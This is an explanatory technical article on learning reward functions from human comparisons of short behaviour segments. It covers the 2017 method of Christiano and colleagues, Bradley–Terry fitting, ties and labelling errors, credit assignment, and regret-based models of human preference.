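# Learning a reward function from human comparisons of short behaviour segments

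## Why people compare short segments of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward, but the rule can instead be learned from human judgements. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A second program estimates a reward rule that would account for these choices, and the agent trains on that estimate. The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games.

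One task was for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. People can easily tell a backflip from a stumble, but a reward function has to work from sensor readings (heights, angles, speeds) and assign a number to every instant, including the crouch before the jump, which doesn't look like part of a flip.

Such a function can be written by hand, and OpenAI's team spent two hours writing one for the backflip, according to the post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The function multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height and, more weakly, with two other measures of its movement. The robot did flip, but OpenAI judged it a lot less elegant than the robot trained on around 900 human choices, which took an evaluator less than an hour. For scrambling an egg or cleaning a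 table, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, it is much less clear what the formula would be, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

The other usual method is demonstration. In imitation learning the agent copies what a person does; in inverse reinforcement learning a program infers a reward function from the person's example. Both need somebody who can perform the task, which is a problem for a simulated robot like Hopper, whose body is unlike a person's. Judging behaviour takes less skill than performing it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but can often give useful feedback.

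### The vocabulary, on a floor of nine squares

As an example, a robot starts in square A1 of a floor divided into a three-by-three grid, with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. Its charger is in C3.

The state is the information that matters for the agent's next decision. Here, it is the square the robot occupies. An action is one of the choices open to the agent: a move up, down, left or right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "go up to row 3, then turn right". A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, such as starting at A1 and moving up to A2, up to A3, right to B3 and right to C3. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the trajectory contains observations instead of states. A segment is a short series of consecutive steps from a trajectory, such as the two steps from A2 to B3.

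The reward function gives each step a number. Let every move cost 1, except the move onto the charger, which earns 10 and ends the run. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, in this case −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. Designers often discount later rewards, which means that they multiply a reward arriving *t* steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

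$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same four moves give a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives, and it keeps the sum finite when a run has no end.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ onward if it follows policy $\pi$. If there is no discount and the robot always takes a shortest route, C2, next to the charger, has a value of 10, B2 has 9, A2 has 8 and the starting square has 7.

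The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's expected result from that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. In B2, which has a value of 9, moving right gives a reward of −1 and leads to a square with a value of 10. The return is 9, so the advantage is 0. Moving left gives a reward of −1 and leads to a square with a value of 8. The return is 7, so the advantage is −2, because the robot has wasted one move and needs another to undo it. An action can have a positive advantage only if the policy is suboptimal, because no action gives a higher expected return than following an optimal policy.

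### The method in outline

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards. The agent that Christiano and colleagues trained never receives these rewards. Their method instead runs three processes at the same time.

In the first process, the agent acts, at random to begin with, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it gets under the current reward estimate. In the second, a program cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them as clips of one to two seconds to a labeller, who is either a person or a program standing in for one. The labeller prefers one clip, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them. In the third, a fitting procedure adjusts the learned reward, a neural network, to all the comparisons collected so far, so that segments with higher total reward are the ones the labeller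 is more likely to prefer. The first process then uses the updated network. Because this loop repeats, the labeller keeps seeing the agent's newest behaviour, including any odd habits that the previous version of the learned reward encouraged.

The fitted reward network lets a person judge a small share of an agent's behaviour and extends those judgements to the rest. OpenAI puts the backflip agent's experience at about 70 hours of simulated time, all of which a person would have had to watch in order to rate it all. Nine hundred pairs of clips contain roughly half an hour to an hour of footage, around one per cent of the total.

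### From whole runs to clips

Researchers were learning rewards from comparisons before 2017, but the early work mostly had experts rank whole runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), started from swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody knows what a single robot should do. An expert therefore cannot write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate its part. Instead, the robot carries out a candidate policy for a fixed number of steps, and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. A clustering algorithm sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into types of situation, and a vector $\mu$ records the share of time that the run spent in each. The program then looks for weights $w$ such that the weighted sum $\langle w, \mu \rangle$ of a better run exceeds that of a worse one by a margin, with some slack for rankings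 that do not fit. Although the expert ranks only whole runs, the program learns a weight for each type of situation, and a high weight marks a type that good runs spend time in.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing each new run according to how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. The expert only had to say whether the run beat the best one so far. They tested the method on two benchmark problems, an underpowered car that must climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment. After about 15 rankings it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. In both problems a program stood in for the expert. For the cancer problem, it preferred whichever twelve-month treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, a rule that can't be used to compare two months taken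 from the middle. But in their plans for further work, Akrour and colleagues note that a real expert might dislike a run because of some fragments of it.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked an expert to compare two short trajectories that begin in the same state and say which is closer to the desired behaviour. Ten steps were enough for some tasks. For balancing a bicycle they used 300, a few seconds of riding out of an episode of 30,000 steps. They argue that short demonstrations are intuitive and manageable for an expert to assess. The shared starting state also helps, because neither policy begins in an easier situation than the other. But it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and some prior idea of which states are worth starting from. Wilson and colleagues learned a policy directly,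 without learning a reward function first, and their expert was again a program, which answered according to a good policy with some noise.

According to *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), experts are more likely to rank demonstrations wrongly when they are long, but using short ones assumes that people can compare sub-behaviours. Akrour and colleagues used long runs, up to 30,000 steps for the bicycle task, which needed about 15 comparisons on average when the simulated user made few mistakes. They also expected a bad judgement of a long run to come generally from one or a few parts of it, and imagined a later system that would ask the user whether the dancing or the running was the problem.

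Christiano and colleagues combined the two lines of work, using a training loop like Akrour's and short clips like Wilson's. They replaced the weighted sums with deep neural networks, which let them handle Atari games and robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. (They describe Akrour's reward as linear in "hand-coded features", but "hand-coded" is a loose description, since automatic clustering produced the features in the first two papers.) Contractors did much of the labelling, working from a task description of one or two sentences. Christiano and colleagues also dropped the common starting state, so the segments generally begin differently, and a labeller may have to compare a robot that is already toppling with one that starts upright. They acknowledge that this makes the answers harder to interpret, but justify the choice by noting that training worked anyway.

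People can compare many more short clips than whole runs in the same amount of time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports gathering about two orders of magnitude more comparisons than Akrour's 2012 and 2014 work, using less than one order of magnitude more human time. This implies that comparing clips takes less than a tenth of the time needed to compare whole runs, which is plausible given that the contractors answered an average query in three to five seconds. The estimate is rough, because no human spent any time ranking in *APRIL*, the 2012 work, and the tasks were far smaller. Short clips also make it much easier to work out which steps led to a person's judgement, since a clip lasts only a second or two and a whole run can last 1,000 steps.

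Christiano and colleagues report that people compared short clips nearly as quickly as individual states, or single frames, and that the answers about clips were significantly more helpful.

### Comparisons rather than scores

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score each one out of ten, mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience, without a measurement. Scores are harder to keep consistent because a labeller's standards can change. Early in training, a clip of a Hopper that gets halfway over before crashing may be the best the labeller has seen and get an eight, but an hour later, among clean flips, the same clip may get a three. Two labellers may also use different parts of the scale even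 when they agree on how to rank every clip. Comparisons avoid both problems because each answer depends only on the two clips shown.

Research on direct ratings supports the same conclusion. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes COACH, a method whose designers treat a person's feedback as relative to the agent's current policy, closer to an advantage than to a reward. One reason is that people praise the same action less as the agent improves.

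Some outcomes are hard to score. Anyone who designs a numerical reward for a medical application has to assign a number to the patient's death. Akrour and colleagues, discussing earlier work on this problem, call any such number fairly arbitrary and note that its effect on the resulting policy is hard to examine except by trial and error. A doctor who could not justify the number may still be able to say which of two courses of treatment went better.

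Christiano and colleagues ran the one experiment on this question, but they replaced the human with a program that reported the true total reward of each segment, and fitted the learned reward to those totals. On the robot tasks this did much worse than fitting to comparisons, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that predicting them exactly is hard. On the Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Because the program's scores were perfect, the experiment doesn't show how consistently people score segments. It does suggest that comparisons would be useful on some tasks even if the labeller scored without error.

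Comparisons also have drawbacks. An answer records which segment the person preferred, but not by how much. People also make more mistakes when the two options are closer in quality. Akrour and colleagues expect this to be a problem at the start of training, when all the options are equally bad, and near the end, when they are all good.

A harder problem is that the labeller sees so little. Suppose two segments on the nine-square floor both start in A1. In one, the robot goes up twice, to A3. In the other, it goes up and comes straight back. Each segment takes two moves and has rewards that sum to −2, so a labeller who went by those sums would call them equal. Most people would probably pick the first because it ends two squares from the charger, but they would then be judging something outside the clip.

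In Akrour's method, an expert ranks whole runs and the program infers the value of their parts. In Christiano's method, people compare segments lasting a second or two, and a reward function fitted to their answers assigns a number to every step. The agent then maximises the sum of those numbers over whole runs that nobody has compared. What justifies using judgements of such short segments to decide which whole run is better?

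## Fitting one reward function to the comparisons

The standard fit assumes that each step of behaviour has a reward and that a person comparing two segments is more likely to choose the one with the higher total reward. A whole run's total is then a sum of the same per-step rewards, so rewards estimated from short segments can also be used to rank whole runs. However, people may judge segments by something other than total reward.

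### From rewards to a predicted choice

Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the learned reward at step $t$, where the agent sees observation $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The score of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum over its steps:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Every step in the clip counts equally because there is no discount. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the labeller as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that adding a discount would also have been reasonable.

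The next step turns two scores into the probability that the labeller prefers the first segment:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Chess federations use the same idea in Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Since only the difference matters, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction about segments of equal length, so comparing such segments cannot determine the constant.

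The last step measures how badly the predictions match the answers. For each comparison, let $p$ be the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first segment, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the labeller chose that segment and 0 if they chose the other. The fit looks for the reward function that minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \,\big]$$

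If the current rewards give a segment an 88% chance of being picked and the labeller picks it, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the labeller picks the other segment, it adds 2.13. When many people answer the same question, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of each answer equals the share of people who gave it.

Each answer records only which segment a labeller preferred, but the fit can infer the size of the difference in reward from how consistently labellers prefer one segment. A pair that splits labellers 88 to 12 implies a larger difference in reward than one that splits them 73 to 27. In practice labellers rarely see the same pair twice, so the neural network has to pool the answers to similar pairs.

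### An example with three states

Suppose an agent can be in one of three states, a, b or c, and the reward depends only on the state. Labellers compare segments of two steps, and 73% of them choose (a,b) over (a,a). The state a that both segments share cancels out:

$$[r(a) + r(b)] - [r(a) + r(a)] = r(b) - r(a) \approx \log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

They choose (a,c) over (a,a) 88% of the time, and the same calculation gives $r(c) - r(a) \approx 2$. The constant is arbitrary, so we can set $r(a) = 0$, which gives $r(b) = 1$ and $r(c) = 2$.

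The fitted reward function also predicts the answers to questions that labellers weren't asked. The segments (b,b) and (a,c) both total 2, so it predicts that labellers would split 50–50 between them. It also ranks all 59,049 possible ten-step trajectories, although it was fitted to only two questions about two-step segments. For example, a trajectory with six visits to c and four to a totals 12, so it ranks above one with ten visits to b, which totals 10.

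A lot depends on the percentages here. If all we knew was that people like c better than b and b better than a, we couldn't say whether six visits to c and four to a are better than ten visits to b. With $r(c) = 1.5$ the mixed run would total 9 and lose. The ranking needs the ratio between the rewards, and we got that ratio from how often labellers disagreed, using an assumed curve. (It also needs the value of a step not to depend on the steps around it.)

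These two questions would be less informative if the labeller never erred. If everyone chose (a,b) over (a,a), a difference of 5 would fit better than 4, 6 better than 5, and so on without limit. The same would hold for c, so the answers would not show whether b or c was worth more. In many of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller like this, which always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. With such a labeller, information about relative size has to come from questions that trade one state off against another, such as (b,b) against (a,c).

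### Ties and "can't tell"

A labeller who calls two segments equally good gives each a label of one half. The loss for that label is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together. If the labeller answers "can't tell", Christiano and colleagues leave the pair out. In their pendulum task, two pendulums that have both fallen over are a tie, but if a pendulum is off the side of the screen, the labeller has nothing to judge. Leaving that pair out avoids recording a false tie, but provides no evidence about what the agent does off screen.

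Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss is a common shortcut. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* sets it beside a formula that Davidson proposed in 1970, which treats a tie as a third outcome. In terms of segment scores, the probability that the labeller prefers the first segment becomes

$$\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)} + \nu\, e^{(\hat R(\sigma^1) + \hat R(\sigma^2))/2}}$$

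where $\nu$ reflects how readily labellers call a tie. Ties are then most likely between equal segments but can also happen between unequal ones. Rao and Kupper had published another three-outcome formula in 1967, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes both as ways to train language models on tied answers.

This shortcut biases the fit. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derived the size of the bias for comparisons of language-model answers in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper formula and, when they have no "tie" button, choose at random between answers they consider tied, which has the same average effect on the loss as a half-and-half label. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit then underestimates every difference. If labellers call half of all truly equal pairs ties, a true difference of 1 is estimated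 as about 0.77 and a true difference of 2 as about 1.61. Small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones, which can change the ranking of trajectories, whereas shrinking all differences by the same proportion would not. In the three-state example, five visits to c and five to a would now beat ten visits to b, when they should draw. The distortion is modest and matters most for such close calls.

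Some researchers let labellers give any value between 0 and 1. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put such graded labels into the same loss. For a label of 0.87, the loss is lowest when the segments' predicted rewards differ by about 1.9, so a single label can suggest how much better one segment is. They report higher rewards than with ordinary labels on simulated robot tasks, but a program generated the grades. It based each grade on how good the better segment was compared with all segments seen so far, and ignored how far the other segment fell short. Two excellent and nearly identical segments would therefore get a label close to 1.

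### How one label spreads over many steps

In the Atari experiments, each segment had 25 steps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a labeller might prefer a clip in which the ball breaks a brick at step 12 to one in which no brick breaks. The loss depends only on each clip's total reward, and every step counts equally toward that total, so the loss has the same slope for all 25 steps of the preferred clip. If the rewards of the 50 steps were separate numbers that all started at 0, fitting a difference of 2 between the totals would raise each reward in the preferred clip by 0.04 and lower each reward in the other by 0.04. The reward for the step that broke the brick would therefore rise no more than the rewards for the steps spent waiting for the ball.

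Other comparisons correct this. Waiting also happens in clips that labellers reject, so over many comparisons its reward goes down about as often as it goes up, while the reward for breaking a brick mostly goes up. This works even if no two clips share an identical frame, because a single network computes the reward of every step and usually gives similar frames similar rewards. A label on one clip therefore also changes the rewards in similar clips.

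More answers don't help separate the rewards if they add no new overlap between segments. Suppose labellers had only compared (b,c) with (a,a), and had chosen (b,c) 95% of the time. With $r(a) = 0$, this gives $r(b) + r(c) \approx 3$. Rewards of 1 and 2 fit as well as 3 and 0, and a fit that starts from equal rewards would end at 1.5 each. Asking the same question a thousand more times would give a more accurate estimate of the total, but no information about how to split it between b and c. Comparing (a,b) with (a,a) would determine the split by giving an estimate of $r(b)$.

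*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, states that, in general, comparisons can identify only those directions in the reward model's parameters that change reward differences. If a robot crouches before every jump in the clips, the labels don't reveal whether people liked the crouch or the jump. The fitted model will still assign a reward to each, and if it divides the reward wrongly, the error starts to matter when the agent learns to crouch without jumping.

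In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse the estimates for single steps are than their sums, using ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, and 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, labelled by a program. They fitted an advantage to each step instead of a reward, but with the same sum and the same logistic loss. They then trained policies to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The policies succeeded 78% of the time when the weight came from the total for the whole segment, and 63% or 67%, depending on the type of network, when it came from the estimate for the single step. Single-step weights did worse as segments grew longer, with most of the drop occurring by a length of about 16 steps.

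The single-step estimates still did better than behaviour cloning, which imitates without using any learned advantage and scored 57%. With only 50 comparisons, however, they did slightly worse than cloning. The setup also favoured whole-segment weights, because the recorded behaviour came from four policies of different skill, so a good segment tended to be good throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better where good and bad actions alternate.

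Shorter segments would spread each label over fewer steps, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a likely trade-off, because longer segments cover more combinations of events. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead replaces the equally weighted sum with one that weights steps differently. It also uses a small set of expert demonstrations alongside the comparisons, so it again requires someone who can perform the task, though only a few times.

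### The refinements of 2017

Christiano and colleagues made several additions to the basic fit after early experiments suggested that they helped. Most deal with the shortage of data. Their reward network for the robot tasks had two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and in the main human experiments it learned from 700 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, and averaged their outputs. Each network got its own dataset, made by drawing comparisons at random with replacement from the full set until the new set was the same size, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. Networks trained on different draws make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Disagreement between the networks also shows where the reward is uncertain, and the researchers used it to choose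 new pairs of segments for people to compare.

Before averaging, they normalised each network's rewards separately. Suppose one network gives a, b and c the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 10 and 5. The plain average is 0, 5.5 and 3.5, which follows the second network's order only because its numbers are larger. Shifting both sets of rewards to a mean of zero and scaling them to the same spread makes the averages for b and c equal, which is fair because the networks disagree about their order. The networks' scales can differ like this when answers are nearly unanimous, because the data then barely constrain the size of the differences in reward. Rescaling doesn't change the agent's goal, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the ranking of trajectories the same.

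For each network, Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, as a validation set. A random draw of the same size as a large dataset, made with replacement, misses the same share on average, so the number probably comes from the resampling, although they don't say so. They regularised each network with a penalty on the squared size of its weights, and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A network that memorises its training comparisons has a much higher loss on the validation set, while one under too heavy a penalty does about equally badly on both sets. The penalty also stops the rewards from growing without limit when all the answers agree.

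The last change concerns mistakes. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer falls to almost nothing when one segment is much better. People who compare hundreds of clips make some errors even on obvious pairs, for instance by pressing the wrong arrow key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time:

$$\hat P' = 0.9\, \hat P + 0.05$$

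A reward difference of 2 now gives a predicted probability of 84% instead of 88%, and no prediction can go above 95% or below 5%. This limits how much one mistaken answer can affect the fit. If the predicted difference is 10 and the labeller picks the worse segment, that answer adds 10 to the loss under the plain model. Fitting can lower this loss by shrinking the difference, even though many other answers may support it. With the random-answer term, a single answer never adds more than 3.

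The assumed error rate also changes the reward differences inferred from the same answers. In the three-state example, splits of 73% and 88% now correspond to differences of about 1.1 and 2.5, and the prediction for (b,b) against (a,c) falls from 50% to 45%. Nobody was asked to make that comparison, so the prediction depends partly on an error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed and did not estimate from their labellers.

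The published evidence for these refinements is uneven. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments without the weight penalty and without the ensemble, but in the runs without the ensemble they also chose the pairs at random, so the effects of those two changes can't be separated. They list no ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) for the 10% rate.

None of the refinements deals with labellers who want different things. If half of them care about speed and half about smoothness, they split 50–50 on a pair where one segment is faster and the other smoother, and the fit treats the two segments as equally good. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the summed reward and the logistic loss but replaced the single reward estimator with four, mixed in proportions that depend on the segment. The method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks,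 though it was not the best on every task. The mixture does not depend on the labeller, so the model still makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair.

### Fitting totals by regression

When Christiano and colleagues fitted the learned reward to the true segment totals $R(\sigma)$ instead of comparisons, the network minimised the squared error:

$$\sum_\sigma \big( R(\sigma) - \hat R(\sigma) \big)^2$$

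Regression on the true totals did much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though the totals determine every comparison. The problem must therefore lie in the fit rather than in the information, and rewards of very different sizes can cause it. Suppose that one segment has a true total of 200 and two others have totals of 2 and 1. Estimating the first at 190 adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the other two adds only 2, so regression mainly reduces the error on the large total. In the comparison loss, an error of 10 in a difference of almost 200 adds practically nothing, but reversing the two small totals raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

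Clipping the rewards to between −1 and 1, as in the Atari games, removes most of this problem. Clipping would not have worked for the robot tasks, because the relative sizes of the rewards affect what the agent learns there.

Later work supports the explanation and weakens the general case for comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. For one kind, a program sorted segment returns into ten equal-width bins and used the bin as a rating from 1 to 10, so a single huge return could not dominate the squared error. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. The kind that generally did best scored a cluster of similar single steps, so there was no segment to spread the credit over. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback would be difficult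 to collect from real people.

A method can also keep the ratings and discard their scale. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) takes one segment from each rating class, ranks the segments by predicted return and minimises the squared error between these ranks and the ratings. It uses a smooth version of ranking so that the network can learn from it. In tests with simulated feedback, the agent reached higher final returns on four of six control tasks than with an earlier rating method or any of three comparison-based methods. The tests allowed as many ratings as comparisons, although a person has to watch two segments to make a comparison.

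Kharyal and colleagues then had eight people rate segments from one or both of two robot tasks. The participants used from 4 to 12 grades, and often gave different grades to segments with similar true returns. Agents still performed better when trained on rewards learned by ranking than on rewards learned by the earlier rating method. However, the researchers fitted a separate set of rewards for each participant, so they never had to reconcile different people's grades. They also did not ask the participants for comparisons.

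## What people judge when they compare two segments

The fit in the previous section assumes that labellers judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. By that measure, going up twice from A1 on the nine-square floor is no better than going up once and coming back. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge the quality of the agent's decisions instead. Marklund and Van Roy argued in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that people also count what they expect to happen after the segment ends. Both proposals are preference models, formulas that turn a reward function into the probability that a labeller prefers one segment to another. They keep the logistic curve and change only the score that goes into it.

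### Four ways to score a segment

Suppose a segment passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, with action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$ at each step. Its partial return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Regret measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of optimal ones. It uses the optimal advantage $A^*$, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

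A segment of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. Since lower regret is better, the model puts the negated regret into the logistic function.

The formula becomes simpler when transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible outcome. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is then the reward plus the value of the next state, and the values of all the states in the middle cancel:

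$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) \Big)$$

The bracket contains the reward the agent has collected plus the most it can still get. Regret is the best return available at the start minus this sum.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reverse the sign of this last expression and treat it as a separate model, the change in expected return:

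$$\Big( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) \Big) - V^*(s_0)$$

With deterministic transitions it always equals the negated regret. When chance plays a part, the two can differ.

Marklund and Van Roy's score, the bootstrapped return, leaves out the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

$V$ has no star here because it is the return the labeller expects from the last state onward, and that expectation may be wrong.

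The table gives the four scores for three segments on the nine-square floor, for a labeller whose expectations are correct.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → A2 → A3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A1 → A2 → A1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| B2 → A2 → B2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 7 |

Partial return predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. The other three models give the first segment an 88% chance against the second, but their predictions differ for the first and third. In the third segment the robot starts closer to the charger but ends where it began. Regret still gives the first segment 88%, whereas bootstrapped return predicts an even split because it counts the closer start in the third segment's favour. This difference matters for Christiano and colleagues' method because the two segments being compared generally begin in different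 states.

If transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, all four models make the same prediction, because there are no later states to value. The choice of model therefore matters most for segments taken from the middle of a run.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a larger gap. On a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, one segment takes two steps away from the goal and another takes two steps towards it. Both have a partial return of −2. Each step away has an advantage of −2, like the move left from B2, so the first segment has a regret of 4 and the second has a regret of 0. The partial return model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers the second segment, and the regret model predicts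 about 98%. The 98% depends on the unit of reward. If the reward were −0.25 per step, the first segment's regret would be 1 and the prediction would be 73%, so researchers also have to fit the scale when they compare the models with real answers.

Partial return can also favour the wrong segment. In another example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for the scrape and −100 for a crash. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second −5, so the partial return model gives a 99% chance that the labeller prefers the first. If the first car was safe at the start and can no longer stop in time by the end of the clip, its regret is 100. The second car's regret is 0 because it did the best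 it could.

The second car gets no credit for having been in danger, because the optimal value of its first state is already calculated as if the driver will escape. A person who thought the car was bound to crash would probably be more impressed.

### Good decisions and good luck

A lottery ticket shows how regret differs from the change in expected return. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 1,000 with a chance of one in ten thousand. Its average payout is 0.1, so buying it loses 0.9 on average and the optimal decision is not to buy. In one segment the agent buys a ticket and wins, and in the other it doesn't buy one. The winning segment has a partial return of 999, and its change in expected return is also 999 if nothing else is at stake. A model based on either measure predicts that the labeller will almost certainly choose the winning segment. Regret uses the average result of buying instead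 of the actual one, so the winning segment has a regret of 0.9, and the regret model predicts that 71% of labellers will prefer the segment without a ticket.

A teacher who wants the agent to make good decisions should answer as the regret model predicts. But a winning ticket and a losing ticket have the same regret, so the model also predicts that labellers who compare them will split evenly, which is hard to believe. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* acknowledges that it assumes people prefer the better decision even when it has the worse outcome, and suggests that people can judge by either decision or outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

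Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the same disagreement with a delivery van that enters a tunnel and comes out of another chosen at random, possibly on top of a sheep, which carries a penalty of 50. The change in expected return favours the run that ends in the best position, while regret favours the run with the best decisions.

### The delivery study

Researchers can't test which model fits real answers without knowing the labeller's reward function, because they need it to calculate regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* therefore taught a reward function to its subjects, who were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They learned a task in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on a square adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay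 in place after the van drives over them, but a coin at best cancels the penalty for the move. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the run.

In the instructions, the researchers gave all these rewards as dollar amounts and told subjects to maximise the van's financial outcome. Subjects drove the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules, and then twice on the map used in the study. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

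The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 subjects for scoring too low on a test of the rules. They also removed all the answers of another 35 who, at least once, preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences, so the results describe the third of the recruits who understood the task best.

The first batch of questions was chosen to include many pairs on which partial return and regret favour different segments. This makes the test more sensitive, but the gap between the models might not be the same with randomly chosen segments.

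The researchers collected a second batch for the sole purpose of helping the partial-return model, because the rewards it learned from the first batch led to a policy much worse than moving at random. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal, the policy scored −12.7. Regret scored 0.999 on the same data. The problem was the constant that comparisons of equally long segments leave undetermined. If it makes the learned reward for an ordinary move positive, the van has a reason never to arrive. Some of the new pairs therefore contained segments that ended after different numbers of moves, and others set a segment that ended the run against one that did not. Taking out just the pairs with early endings brought the score back to −12.7. (An appendix puts the second batch at 311 preferences, but the first had 1,437, which leaves 375.)

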